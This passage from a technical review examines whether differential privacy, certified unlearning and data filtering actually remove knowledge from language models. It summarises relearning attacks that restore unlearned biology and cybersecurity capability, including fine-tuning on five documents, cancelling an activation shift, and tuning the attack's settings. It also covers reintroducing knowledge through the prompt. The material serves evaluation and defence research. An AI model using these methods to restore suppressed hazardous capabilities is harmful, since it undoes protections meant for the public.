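Suppose one record contains a secret X, the attacker knows all the other records, and δ is zero. Whatever the secret is, no weight file is more than e^ε times as likely as it would have been without the record. The KL divergence from the distribution without the record is the average logarithm of that ratio, so it is at most ε nats. Mutual information can't exceed this divergence averaged over the possible secrets, which gives

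I(X; weights) ≤ ε nats ≈ 1.44 × ε bits.

At ε = 2, the weights reveal at most 2.9 bits about the record, however long it is. A δ above zero adds a small chance of a larger leak.

As with certified unlearning, the protection depends on how easy the secret is to guess. At ε = 2, an attacker with one guess has at most a 7.4 in a million chance of guessing a random six-digit code, but up to a 93% chance of guessing the valve setting.

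### A fact in ten records

If ten records state the same fact, removing one of them can change the probability of a result by up to a factor of e^ε, and removing all ten can change it by up to a factor of e^(10ε). This rule is called group privacy. With ε = 2 per record, the factor for all ten is e^20, or about 485 million. An attack that works one time in a million on a model trained without the ten records could then work almost every time on a model trained with them.

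*Memorization Is Not Extraction* shows that multiplying ε by the number of copies is slightly too pessimistic. This table uses the exact rule for copies, with ε = 2 per record and δ = 0, for an attacker who gets one guess at the six-digit code.

| Records containing the code | ε for the group | Limit on the attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.2% |
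| 6 | 12 | 16% |
| 7 | 14 | 89% |
| 10 | 20 | 99.97% |

The correction makes no practical difference here, since the simple rule gives 99.9999998% for ten records. Protection disappears quickly between the fifth and seventh copies, and sooner for a fact that is easier to guess.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) describes a differentially private model whose weights Google released. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and science articles as an earlier model, Gemma 2. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

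The privacy guarantee counts each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. The software splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together. It can also sample the same document up to seven times, although the number is below three for most sources. The guarantee treats these repeated sequences as separate records, so a code that appears in only one document can appear in seven sequences, for which the table gives a limit of 89%.

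The allowance δ also grows with the number of sequences. By the standard formula, it reaches 0.8% for ten sequences and exceeds 100% for thirteen, at which point the inequality holds for any two models. Google might be able to prove tighter limits for groups from the details of the training run, but the published guarantee is for single sequences.

The guarantee also does not limit the total amount of information the model stores. The training data contain about 12.7 billion sequences, and a limit of 2.9 bits for each adds up to about 37 billion bits. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, a model of this size can store only about a tenth of that.

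Google acknowledges this in its announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that if many sequences contain information relevant to it, the model can generally provide it. The first claim is fair for a fact that is hard to guess but too strong for something like the valve setting. The second means that the guarantee cannot certify the removal of dangerous knowledge that appears in many textbooks and papers. Sinha and McKenna add that where data clearly belong to particular users, protecting each user's whole contribution would be better than protecting single sequences.

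To test for memorization, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact matches, and no near matches with up to 10% of the text changed. Every non-private Gemma model they compared had a detectable rate of memorization. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, but a model can store a fact without reproducing any document that states it.

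### The cost in knowledge

Private training made the model much less useful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles, split the results into claims and checked each against the real article. The last two rows of this table give the percentages of claims that the real articles supported. The other rows are benchmark scores from Google's report.

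| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019, not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Articles on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Articles on AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

The science articles are all Wikipedia articles written after 2020, so they were probably in VaultGemma's training data and can't have been in GPT-2's, yet the two models did about equally well on them. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is due to Gemma 3's newer design rather than privacy. But Gemma 2 2B, which had the same training data as VaultGemma and about twice as many weights, scored 50.3 on science and 49.4 on AI.

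Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a model trained with differential privacy must see a fact to learn it. They trained a small GPT-2 for 15 passes over invented facts about the capitals of fictional places, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. VaultGemma might need a very different number of repetitions, because the effect of the noise depends on the batch size and VaultGemma's batches contain about half a million sequences.

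A private model can therefore fail to learn a fact even when its guarantee no longer covers that fact. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) found the same with personal data in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models, including VaultGemma, on texts containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the words that came before each address or number.

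Without private fine-tuning, Gemma 2 2B leaked 88% of the items that appeared ten times in its fine-tuning data. VaultGemma leaked 46% of those that appeared 50 times, because private pretraining doesn't protect data added later. With private fine-tuning at ε = 5, none of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded, even though multiplying ε by the number of copies gives an ε of 250 for an item repeated 50 times. Clipping the gradients without adding noise didn't prevent leakage, and one model trained that way leaked every item repeated 50 times.

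The attackers in these tests could only prompt the model, so the results don't show that the information is absent from the weights. Privacy also reduced performance again. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers, VaultGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 32%, about chance.

Both of these 2026 studies still used VaultGemma as their privately pretrained model. Google's follow-up, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), covers private fine-tuning. This takes less compute than private pretraining, but Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that it does nothing about what a model memorized during ordinary pretraining.

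### The reference model can have the capability too

Differential privacy and certified unlearning both compare a model with one trained without some of the data. If the second model has the capability, the guarantee allows the first to have it too, even when ε and δ are zero. Larger models and tighter proofs would not solve this problem.

Bogen and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between removing data and controlling outputs. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from an image generator's training data and retrain from scratch, and the new model might still draw Spiderman, because the remaining data could include photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue and the human form would remove far more than the ability to draw Spiderman. The values of ε and δ don't reflect whether the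 developer left out the right data, even with full retraining, which is often called the gold standard of unlearning.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often models can still complete text that was removed from their training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that each model could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the passages.

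In a random sample of these passages, every one had near-copies that the filter had missed. When Liu and colleagues also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the rate fell to about 1%, and more of the remaining completions were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The 40% probably overstates the problem for rare facts. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with another model, notes that the memorized text included many license notices and other boilerplate, which naturally has many near-copies.

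Stricter filters based on shared runs of words also have limits. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on many copies of a short text, replacing about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, at different positions each time. Even a model with half a billion weights could reproduce the original word for word. This was a deliberate attempt to defeat the filter, but it shows that a model can assemble a text from fragments that a filter would pass.

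### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

Retained documents can also imply a removed fact that none of them states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance between "City 50337" and various real cities, all at least 2,000 kilometers away. One distance places the unknown city on a circle, but several together determine its location. After training, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris, name its country and describe what people eat there. It answered without any distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

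In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual tosses, and described a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs alone. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which a model uses facts from earlier in training to draw conclusions about examples it sees later.

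Neither guarantee would prevent this. If a developer deletes every document that identifies City 50337 as Paris, the distances stay in the retain set, and the reference model can learn the city's identity from them. Differential privacy limits the influence of each distance, but by the simple rule, 5,000 statements at ε = 2 have a combined ε of 10,000.

It is less clear how often this happens with real hazardous knowledge. Treutlein and colleagues gave the model thousands of statements about a single secret, and the answer was a city it already knew well. The ability was also unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions. The clues to a dangerous laboratory method would probably be fewer and messier. But their models had to make the inference without writing out any reasoning. Current models can reason at length, so they can combine retained facts when asked a question, even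 if they didn't do so during training.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that a user can also put removed knowledge back through the prompt. In its example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. A user then writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big", "striped" or "cat", and the model would lose the concept of a zebra or a cat too.

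The argument applies even to a model that was never trained on tigers, so better unlearning doesn't address it. How much it matters depends on what the user has to supply. Someone who types the valve setting into the prompt learns nothing when the model repeats it. But if the missing piece is a short definition or a paper that anyone can download, and the model does the difficult work of applying it, removing that piece has achieved very little.

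Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters on what users ask and what models output. These filters can help when users reach the model through a company's interface, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them.

Bogen and colleagues leave privacy out of their argument, but they give a similar example involving it. A developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of many similar people. A user enters the person's address and demographic details, and the model correctly infers a health condition. The deleted records had no influence on the answer, but that would do little to reassure the person.

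### When removing the data is enough

For rare facts that are hard to guess, such as a random password, removing the data is nearly the same as removing the knowledge, because the reference model would almost never produce the fact.

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* gives a precise condition. Let p be the probability that the attacker's best single guess is right without the protected record. The min-entropy of the secret is −log₂ p. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, an attacker who may submit m guesses succeeds with probability at most τ, for any τ up to one half, if

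min-entropy ≥ 1.44 × ε + log₂(m/τ).

With ε = 2, one guess and an acceptable risk of 1 in 1,000, the secret needs at least 12.9 bits. A random six-digit code has 19.9 bits, so it passes. If the attacker can try 1,000 codes, the requirement rises to 22.8 bits and the code fails. If an outsider could name a person's home city one time in 20, the city has only 4.3 bits. It fails even with one guess, because the guarantee allows a success rate of up to 37%.

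This condition also explains an apparent conflict in the research. *Beyond Indistinguishability* shows that a model can be nearly indistinguishable from one trained without a particular record and still carry a high risk of extraction. According to *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, those counterexamples involve secrets with too little min-entropy for differential privacy to protect.

The same calculation works for certified unlearning, with the forget set in place of the record. In both cases, p must account for the retained data and anything else the attacker knows. A paraphrase in another document raises p, and so do clues that together imply the fact. The developer therefore has to find every statement of the fact and be confident that the remaining data don't imply it. This is realistic for a password or an unpublished measurement that appears in one file.

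The length of a text is a poor guide to how hard it is to guess. A competent chemist, or a model trained on chemistry, might reconstruct most of the steps in the one-page recipe from general knowledge, even though the recipe is 24,000 bits long. Only the details that nobody could work out, such as an unusual temperature, count toward the min-entropy. Removing those details could still be worthwhile if the recipe fails without them.

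A broad capability rarely meets the condition, because a model can learn it from many sources. A capability can meet it when the developer can separate all of its sources from the rest of the data. Lee and colleagues' English-only reference model couldn't write Korean because its training data contained no Korean. A forget set containing every source of a dangerous biology capability would probably also include much of ordinary biology.

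## What do relearning attacks show, and what does a failed attack prove?

No proof yet covers the removal of dangerous knowledge from a large language model, so developers test removal with relearning attacks. But if the attack's training text states the valve setting, the model's correct answer afterward may come from either the old weights or that text.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

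Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separate the two with a held-out relearning test. They take removed facts that are independent, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest, and split them at random into two parts, T and V. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V.

Their standard for removal applies to the model's weights. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the unlearned weights would have had the same distribution had the true answer been 1949, so the mutual information between the answer and the weights is zero.

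Since T says nothing about V, the attacked model can have learned about V only from the unlearned weights. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(V; attacked model) ≤ I(V; unlearned weights | T),

where the bar means "for someone who already knows T". Whatever the attack recovers about V must have been in the weights. The inequality works in one direction only. Deeb and Roger add that if accuracy on V stays near chance, the mutual information is "probably low", but that depends on how good the attack was.

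They used three sets of facts that models learn in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into categories with little overlap, and a version of WMDP without questions that share the same information. The fourth set was the random birth years of invented people, which they taught the model before unlearning. T had 628 facts and V had 157. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, so a model couldn't pass just by avoiding one wording.

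Llama 3 8B kept most of the pretrained facts that unlearning was meant to remove, whether the method was RMU, GradDiff or training on wrong answers. After the attack, the unlearned models' accuracy on V was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same attack. The paper's abstract describes this as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, but the actual comparison is fairer because the attack also gives the original model practice with the question format.

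The 88% figure somewhat overstates the attack's success because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% on questions with four options, an unlearned model at 88% of that scores 52.8%, which is 79% of the original's margin over chance. If all four options are equally likely to someone without the knowledge, 60% accuracy on 157 questions requires at least 62 bits of information, and 52.8% requires at least 40, still far from the zero bits that removal requires.

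A Llama model that had never learned the invented birthdays served as a control, and it reached at most 31.2% after the attack. Guessing would give 25%, but the attacker kept the best of up to 36 combinations of learning rate and training length, which can raise a guessing model's score by several points. GradDiff and training on wrong answers worked much better on the birthdays than on pretrained facts, with recovery rates for the birthdays below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a rate that low is close to the score of a model that never learned them. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove. This is a reason for caution about TOFU, which also teaches the model invented facts before removing them.

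Deeb and Roger also checked that the attack could find knowledge they knew was still in a model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate, and then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. The first half was frozen during unlearning, so it must still have contained the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%.

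### Relearning from harmless text

In 2024 Shengyuan Hu and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need any of the removed material to recover what a model has unlearned, and called this benign relearning. After fine-tuning on public medical articles, an unlearned model could again give information about biological weapons. Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter could bring back passages of the novels word for word.

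It is hard to know how much such loosely related text teaches a language model. An experiment on image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, is easier to interpret. They made classifiers unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes, then fine-tuned them on only the retained pictures. For many unlearning methods, accuracy on the removed pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained without those pictures stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the improvement came from information still in the unlearned classifiers' weights.

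The test showed a clear difference only when the removed pictures were unusual. When the researchers removed typical airplanes, the unlearned classifiers behaved much like the retrained one, which could recognize typical airplanes anyway. A relearning test therefore can't reveal leftover knowledge of facts that the reference model can infer without the removed data.

Two studies from 2026 report WMDP results for language models. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses the held-out design of Deeb and Roger on Llama 3.1 8B. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU, on Zephyr 7B. These methods push the hidden states for forget texts in a chosen direction. The direction was random in one model and associated with truthful answers in another. Both models unlearned biology and cybersecurity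 together. The last three columns give the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Unlearned model | Attack data and budget | Tested on | Before attack | After attack | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 80% of the removed cyber facts | Other 20% | 28.7 | 54.6 | 57.6 |
| Llama, best new combination | 80% of the removed cyber facts | Other 20% | 25.9 | 31.6 | 57.6 |
| Zephyr, random direction | 5 biology documents, 3 passes | Biology | 26.8 | 59.0 | 63.9 |
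| Zephyr, random direction | 5 cyber documents, 3 passes | Biology | 26.8 | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| Zephyr, random direction | 5 biology documents, 3 passes | Cyber | 25.3 | 33.6 | 43.3 |
| Zephyr, truth direction | 5 biology documents, 3 passes | Biology | 29.7 | 25.3 | 63.9 |

The biology test has 1,273 questions, so the rise in the third row is about 410 more correct answers. Five documents can't have taught the model that many. More strikingly, five documents about cybersecurity brought back nearly all of the biology score, as the fourth row shows. Apparently one change to the model was hiding both subjects, and training that undid it for one also undid it for the other. Training on biology documents had a weaker effect on the cyber score, which regained about 8 of the 18 points it had lost. Wikipedia articles unrelated to either subject brought back nothing.

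### Why hidden knowledge returns so quickly

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation based on the model's activations. When a model processes the forget texts, its activations vary a great deal along a few dominant directions and only slightly along thousands of minor ones. Unlearning with gradient ascent moved the activations mostly along the dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions, but much less of the change along the minor ones.

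An approximate calculation in the paper gives the share of the change along direction k that an attack of T steps reverses:

1 − exp(−c σₖ² T).

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 90% of the change along one direction. It reverses only 2.3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, and would need 100 times as many steps to reach 90% there. By this formula, low-variance directions protect only against attackers who can run a limited number of steps. The paper argues separately that the training signal along these directions averages out, so even a very long attack couldn't reliably reverse the change. Both arguments treat the network as nearly linear in its weights, which is a rough approximation for a long fine-tuning run.

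The remedy is to leave the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss. On its own, this hardly helped RMU, lowering its score after the attack from 54.6% to 53.9%. The good result in the table came from combining this remedy with a different unlearning loss and a second technique that removes dominant components from the training gradients. General knowledge barely declined, with MMLU at 64.7% compared with 65.1% for the original model.

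A score of 31.6% after the attack is close to the 31.2% that Deeb and Roger got from a model that had never learned the birthdays. But the two tests used different questions, so the similar scores don't show that the cyber facts are gone. Someone who knows nothing about cybersecurity can often rule out one or two implausible options, and practicing on the other 80% of the questions may help with that. To interpret the 31.6%, we would need the score of a model that never had the cyber knowledge and went through the same attack.

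### The reference model's learning curve

That comparison matters even more when the attacker trains on the same text that the test uses. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran such an attack on a Llama of about a billion weights, using TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned on the forget and retain sets together and measured how much of each forgotten answer the model could complete word for word. Scores range from 0, when the model could complete none of the answer, to 1, when it needed no help. Their own method, FRP, zeroes the weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set.

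| Passes over the attack data | Reference model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

The reference model had no knowledge of these authors to recover, yet the reference column shows that it reached 0.365. With more passes it would presumably recite every answer, and then all the models would look the same. So Chen and colleagues can't be quite right to conclude that enough passes will recover the knowledge, whichever method was used to remove it.

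The size of the gap depends on when researchers measure it. RMU led the reference model by 0.81 after five passes but by only 0.63 after ten, because RMU was near the maximum score while the reference model was still learning. A very short attack can miss hidden knowledge, and a very long one can teach so much new material that the hidden knowledge is hard to detect. Researchers therefore need both models' scores throughout the attack.

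The curves also give an estimate of how much training the old weights saved the attacker. The reference model needed ten passes to reach 0.365. If scores rise evenly between the measured points, RMU needed less than one pass to reach that score, NPO about four and a half, and FRP about five and a half. By this measure, FRP did far better than RMU but still fell well short of the reference model.

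Part of FRP's resistance could come from damage to the model. It scored 0.405 on a combined measure of usefulness before the attack, compared with 0.593 for the reference model, and a damaged model may be slower to learn anything. Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing FRP with versions of RMU that were equally useful. FRP still recovered between 1.9 and 4.9 times less, so damage doesn't explain its advantage over RMU. To find out how much damage contributes to the difference between FRP and the reference model, they could teach both models unrelated new facts and compare how fast they learn.

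Siddiqui and colleagues say an unlearned model passes if, after the same fine-tuning, it does no better on the removed material than the retrained model. The attacker should also be able to choose the best settings for each model separately, since settings that work on one may fail on the other. The tests of UNDO by Lee and colleagues met both conditions, but the relearning scores for PARS had no reference model for comparison.

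As with probes, testing on held-out facts still requires a reference model, because a model that trains on the dates of some battles also learns when the war took place, which helps it guess the held-out dates. For knowledge from pretraining, a retrained reference model may be infeasible. The held-out test alone is then the best evidence available, and large recoveries like those in the table are still convincing.

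### When the attack fails

In the multiplier network, all 1,000 stored bits depended on one weight, m, so fine-tuning on ten of them brought back the other 990. Suppose instead that each bit has its own multiplier, and all 1,000 multipliers are 0. Training on ten bits switches on only their ten multipliers. A test on the other 990 bits would find nothing, although they are still in the file and anyone who looks in the right place can read them. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their attack may fail if each fact is hidden in a separate place.

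A relearning attack can also fail because of its settings. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model for one pass at the smallest step size they tried, and it scored 0.047, below the reference model's 0.062. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported successful removal. Doubling the step size raised the score to 0.461. At 20 times the smallest size, the score was only 0.134 because the attack itself was damaging the model. They also compared five standard optimizers at one step size and concluded that three were uninformative, because they either recovered nothing from any model or ruined every model.

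The choice of data made as much difference. The same RMU model stayed at about 0.04 after training on either the retained texts or the forget texts alone, but reached 0.461 after training on both. Another model, unlearned with the same method and the same data, reached 0.291 after training on the retained texts alone. We can therefore infer little from a failed attack on one model, even about other models unlearned with the same method.

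Fine-tuning on harmless text is likely to be a weak test of some methods, because fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to the activation that feeds into it. If a weight's input is active only when the model reads forgotten material, training on other text leaves that weight unchanged. FRP deliberately makes its changes to such weights. Chen and colleagues point out that this protection weakens once the attacker has some of the forgotten text, because that text makes the inputs active again.

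In the last row of the WMDP table, fine-tuning on five biology documents did not restore the accuracy of the model unlearned with the truth direction. Its accuracy ended at 25.3%, about what guessing would give. Its MMLU score fell from 54.9% to 47.4%, which suggests that the fine-tuning damaged the model without reversing the unlearning. Instead of fine-tuning, Dang and colleagues then measured the average shift that unlearning had caused in the model's activations on biology texts and edited the model to cancel it. Accuracy on biology rose to 62.8%, within about a point of the original model's, and accuracy on cybersecurity rose to 40.1%, compared with the original 43.3%.

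Measuring the shift requires the original model, and an attacker who has that model doesn't need to attack the unlearned one. The result still shows that the unlearned weights held the answers to hundreds of questions, because an average shift on biology texts can't contain those answers, least of all the ones about cybersecurity.

Developers have also designed methods to make fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model protected by one of these, RepNoise, using a wider range of settings than usual, and matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model. Siddiqui and colleagues tested another, TAR, on image classifiers and found that it did not make the unlearning it was supposed to protect any more resistant to relearning. A defense can do well in a standard test by slowing down one kind of training, without removing the knowledge.

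Resistance to prompting does not reliably predict resistance to relearning either. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) presents an unlearning method that held up well on TOFU against reworded questions, prompts designed to get past refusals, and strings of tokens optimized to extract answers. Its performance degraded after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. BLADE trains the model to be uncertain about each forgotten token and stops as soon as the uncertainty passes a threshold. The team suspects that this removes just enough to keep the forgotten information out of the outputs, with no safety margin. That is plausible, and it resembles the multiplier network, where training stopped once the outputs were zero. But the fine-tuning used the same material as the test, so some of the apparent recovery could be new learning.

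A long list of failed attacks is better evidence than a short one, but it doesn't give a probability that the next attack will fail. Statistical bounds on that probability assume a random sample of attacks, and an attacker will choose whatever works best. A failed attack is most informative when the same attack, with the same settings, succeeds on a similar model that is known to be hiding the same kind of knowledge. Deeb and Roger used the model with frozen layers for this comparison.

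### Resistance or collapse

An attack also recovers nothing from a model that is too damaged to answer questions, or from one that never unlearned anything. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) found both cases among 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each version on 50 of the removed documents for five passes and measured how much its WMDP accuracy rose.

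| Unlearning methods | Points regained | State of the model before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 | Almost unchanged from the original |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 | Worse on the removed subjects, little change on general text |
| Gradient ascent, GradDiff, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 | Badly damaged on all subjects |

The models in the first and last rows regained the fewest points, but this doesn't show that their unlearning methods are robust. Those in the first row still answered the WMDP questions as well as the original model, so they had nothing to regain. In the last row, gradient ascent had raised the model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text to about a thousand times the original's. The RMU model regained 27.4 points. If the original model scored about 56%, as the figures for the collapsed models imply, that is nearly everything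 RMU had removed.

Ataee and Triantafillou can detect collapse without running an attack. For each model, they measure how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of its predictions to each weight, both on the removed subject and on general text. A large change on general text suggests collapse. Among the eight models that hadn't collapsed, the size of the change on the removed subject had a correlation of 0.76 with recovery. Three of those eight had unlearned nothing, so they had nothing to recover, which probably accounts for much of the correlation.

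The same caution applies to predicting resistance from the distance between the unlearned weights and the original ones. Siddiqui and colleagues found that image classifiers whose weights had moved further tended to be more resistant, and they built new methods that push the weights further away. Chen and colleagues showed that distance can mislead by adding random noise to a 14-billion-weight model, which moved it nearly as far as FRP does. The noisy model scored 56.2% on cybersecurity questions, against 58.3% for the original, so it had unlearned almost nothing. After relearning it scored 53.5%. An evaluator who looked only at the distance and the change in score during relearning would have rated it highly.

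Even a real collapse doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone. In one of Chen and colleagues' TOFU experiments, gradient ascent reduced a model's usefulness to zero. One pass of fine-tuning on the retained texts restored its usefulness to the reference model's level and raised its extraction score from 0.033 to 0.392, while the reference model stayed at 0.059. The attack used none of the forgotten text, but repairing the model's general ability also brought back the removed answers. The attack on Ataee and Triantafillou's collapsed models might also have recovered more if it had repaired them first, since fine-tuning on 50 documents about dangerous subjects is a poor way to restore general ability.

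### Models that never learned the material

A developer can avoid the question of what the weights still hold by keeping the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over as many as 10,000 steps. This was more than ten times what existing methods for finished models could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

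For comparison, the five documents that restored most of Zephyr's biology capability came to at most about 15,000 tokens, counting all three passes. The models and tests differ, so the 20,000-fold difference in tokens is only a rough guide. Still, it is about what we should expect if one attacker is restoring access to knowledge the model still has and the other has to teach it a subject.

Filtered models are also useful as reference models because they show how fast a model of realistic size learns a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Such a model lacks only what the filter removed, and a determined attacker with enough text can still teach it the subject. Filtering therefore makes the attack take more work but doesn't prevent it, and the same is true of unlearning that produces a model equally resistant to relearning.

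Any filter will misjudge some documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Igor Shilov and colleagues, late 2025) presents a training method that is meant to tolerate such mistakes better. Text labeled as dangerous can change only a reserved set of weights, which the developer later deletes. Ideally, the model will also come to rely on those weights when it processes dangerous text that wasn't labeled. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia, restoring the lost performance took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU. RMU is a weak baseline, as the experiments above show, so the comparison with a model never trained on the biology articles is more informative.

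Neither approach solves the problem that Shumailov and colleagues raise, that a user can supply missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a search tool retrieved it.

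## Can counting the bits in fine-tuning tell recovery from teaching?

A held-out relearning test keeps the test answers out of the attacker's training data. Another approach lets the attacker train on anything, even the test answers, but limits how much information the fine-tuning can put into the model. If the model then shows more knowledge than the fine-tuning could have supplied, the rest must already have been in the weights.

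### The count for a thousand questions

Suppose an unlearned model scores no better than chance on 1,000 four-option questions. The answers are independent, and all four options are equally likely to someone without the removed knowledge. An attacker changes ten weights, whose positions were chosen at random beforehand, and the model then answers 70% of the questions correctly.

By Fano's inequality, 70% accuracy takes at least

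1,000 × (2 − H₂(0.3) − 0.3 × log₂3) ≈ 643 bits

of information about the answers. Of the 2 bits of uncertainty in each question, the formula subtracts what is still uncertain once the model has answered: whether it is right, and which of the other three options is correct if it is wrong. Each of the ten new weights is a 16-bit number, so together they carry at most 160 bits. At least 483 bits must have come from the original weights.

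Counting the possible updates gives the same result. Ten 16-bit numbers have 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations of values. If the original weights held nothing about the answers, each combination would have at most a 2⁻⁶⁴³ chance of scoring 70%, so the chance that any of them would is at most 2⁻⁴⁸³. This bound holds however the attacker found the ten numbers. Allowing 16 bits per weight is also generous, since *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight.

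The random positions matter because, in a model with 8 billion weights, an attacker who picked the positions after seeing the answers could encode another 307 bits in that choice. That would leave only 176 bits to attribute to the original weights. Guessable questions also weaken the argument. If a model without the knowledge could get each question right 40% of the time by ruling out implausible options, the requirement would fall from 643 bits to about 265.

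Updates in real attacks are rarely small enough for this argument to apply. One relearning attack restored 59% accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. If the questions were independent and the model could otherwise only guess at random, that score would require at least 476 bits from the update. Thirty weights can hold that much, and ordinary fine-tuning changes millions or billions of them.

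Counting bits also can't show whether a small fact was already in the original weights. Any update of 1 bit or more could have supplied the valve setting. Similarly, telling a model which of 4,000 cities is "City 50337" takes about 12 bits, after which it can answer hundreds of questions about that city. Those answers come almost entirely from the original weights, but the link between the name and Paris could have been absent from them.

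Capabilities are harder still, because the correct answers follow from rules. A few lines of code can multiply any two numbers, so a perfect score on a million multiplication problems doesn't prove that a model needed a million bits, or even a thousand. Researchers therefore compare how much information different models need to acquire a skill.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for this comparison. It is based on the information in the training labels (the correct answers the model learns to predict) rather than the size of the update.

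They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. For each question, Alice sends the answer in a code based on the model's current predictions. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so less likely answers take more bits. Both then train their copies on that answer before going on to the next question. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent any weights.

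The total length of the message is the sequential description length. Part of it pays for answers that even the final model can't fully predict. Excess description length, or EDL, subtracts that part:

EDL = total message length − n × (average cost of a new answer under the final model),

where n is the number of training examples and the new answers come from separate test questions. Training may go on for more passes over the same data, but Alice pays for each answer only once.

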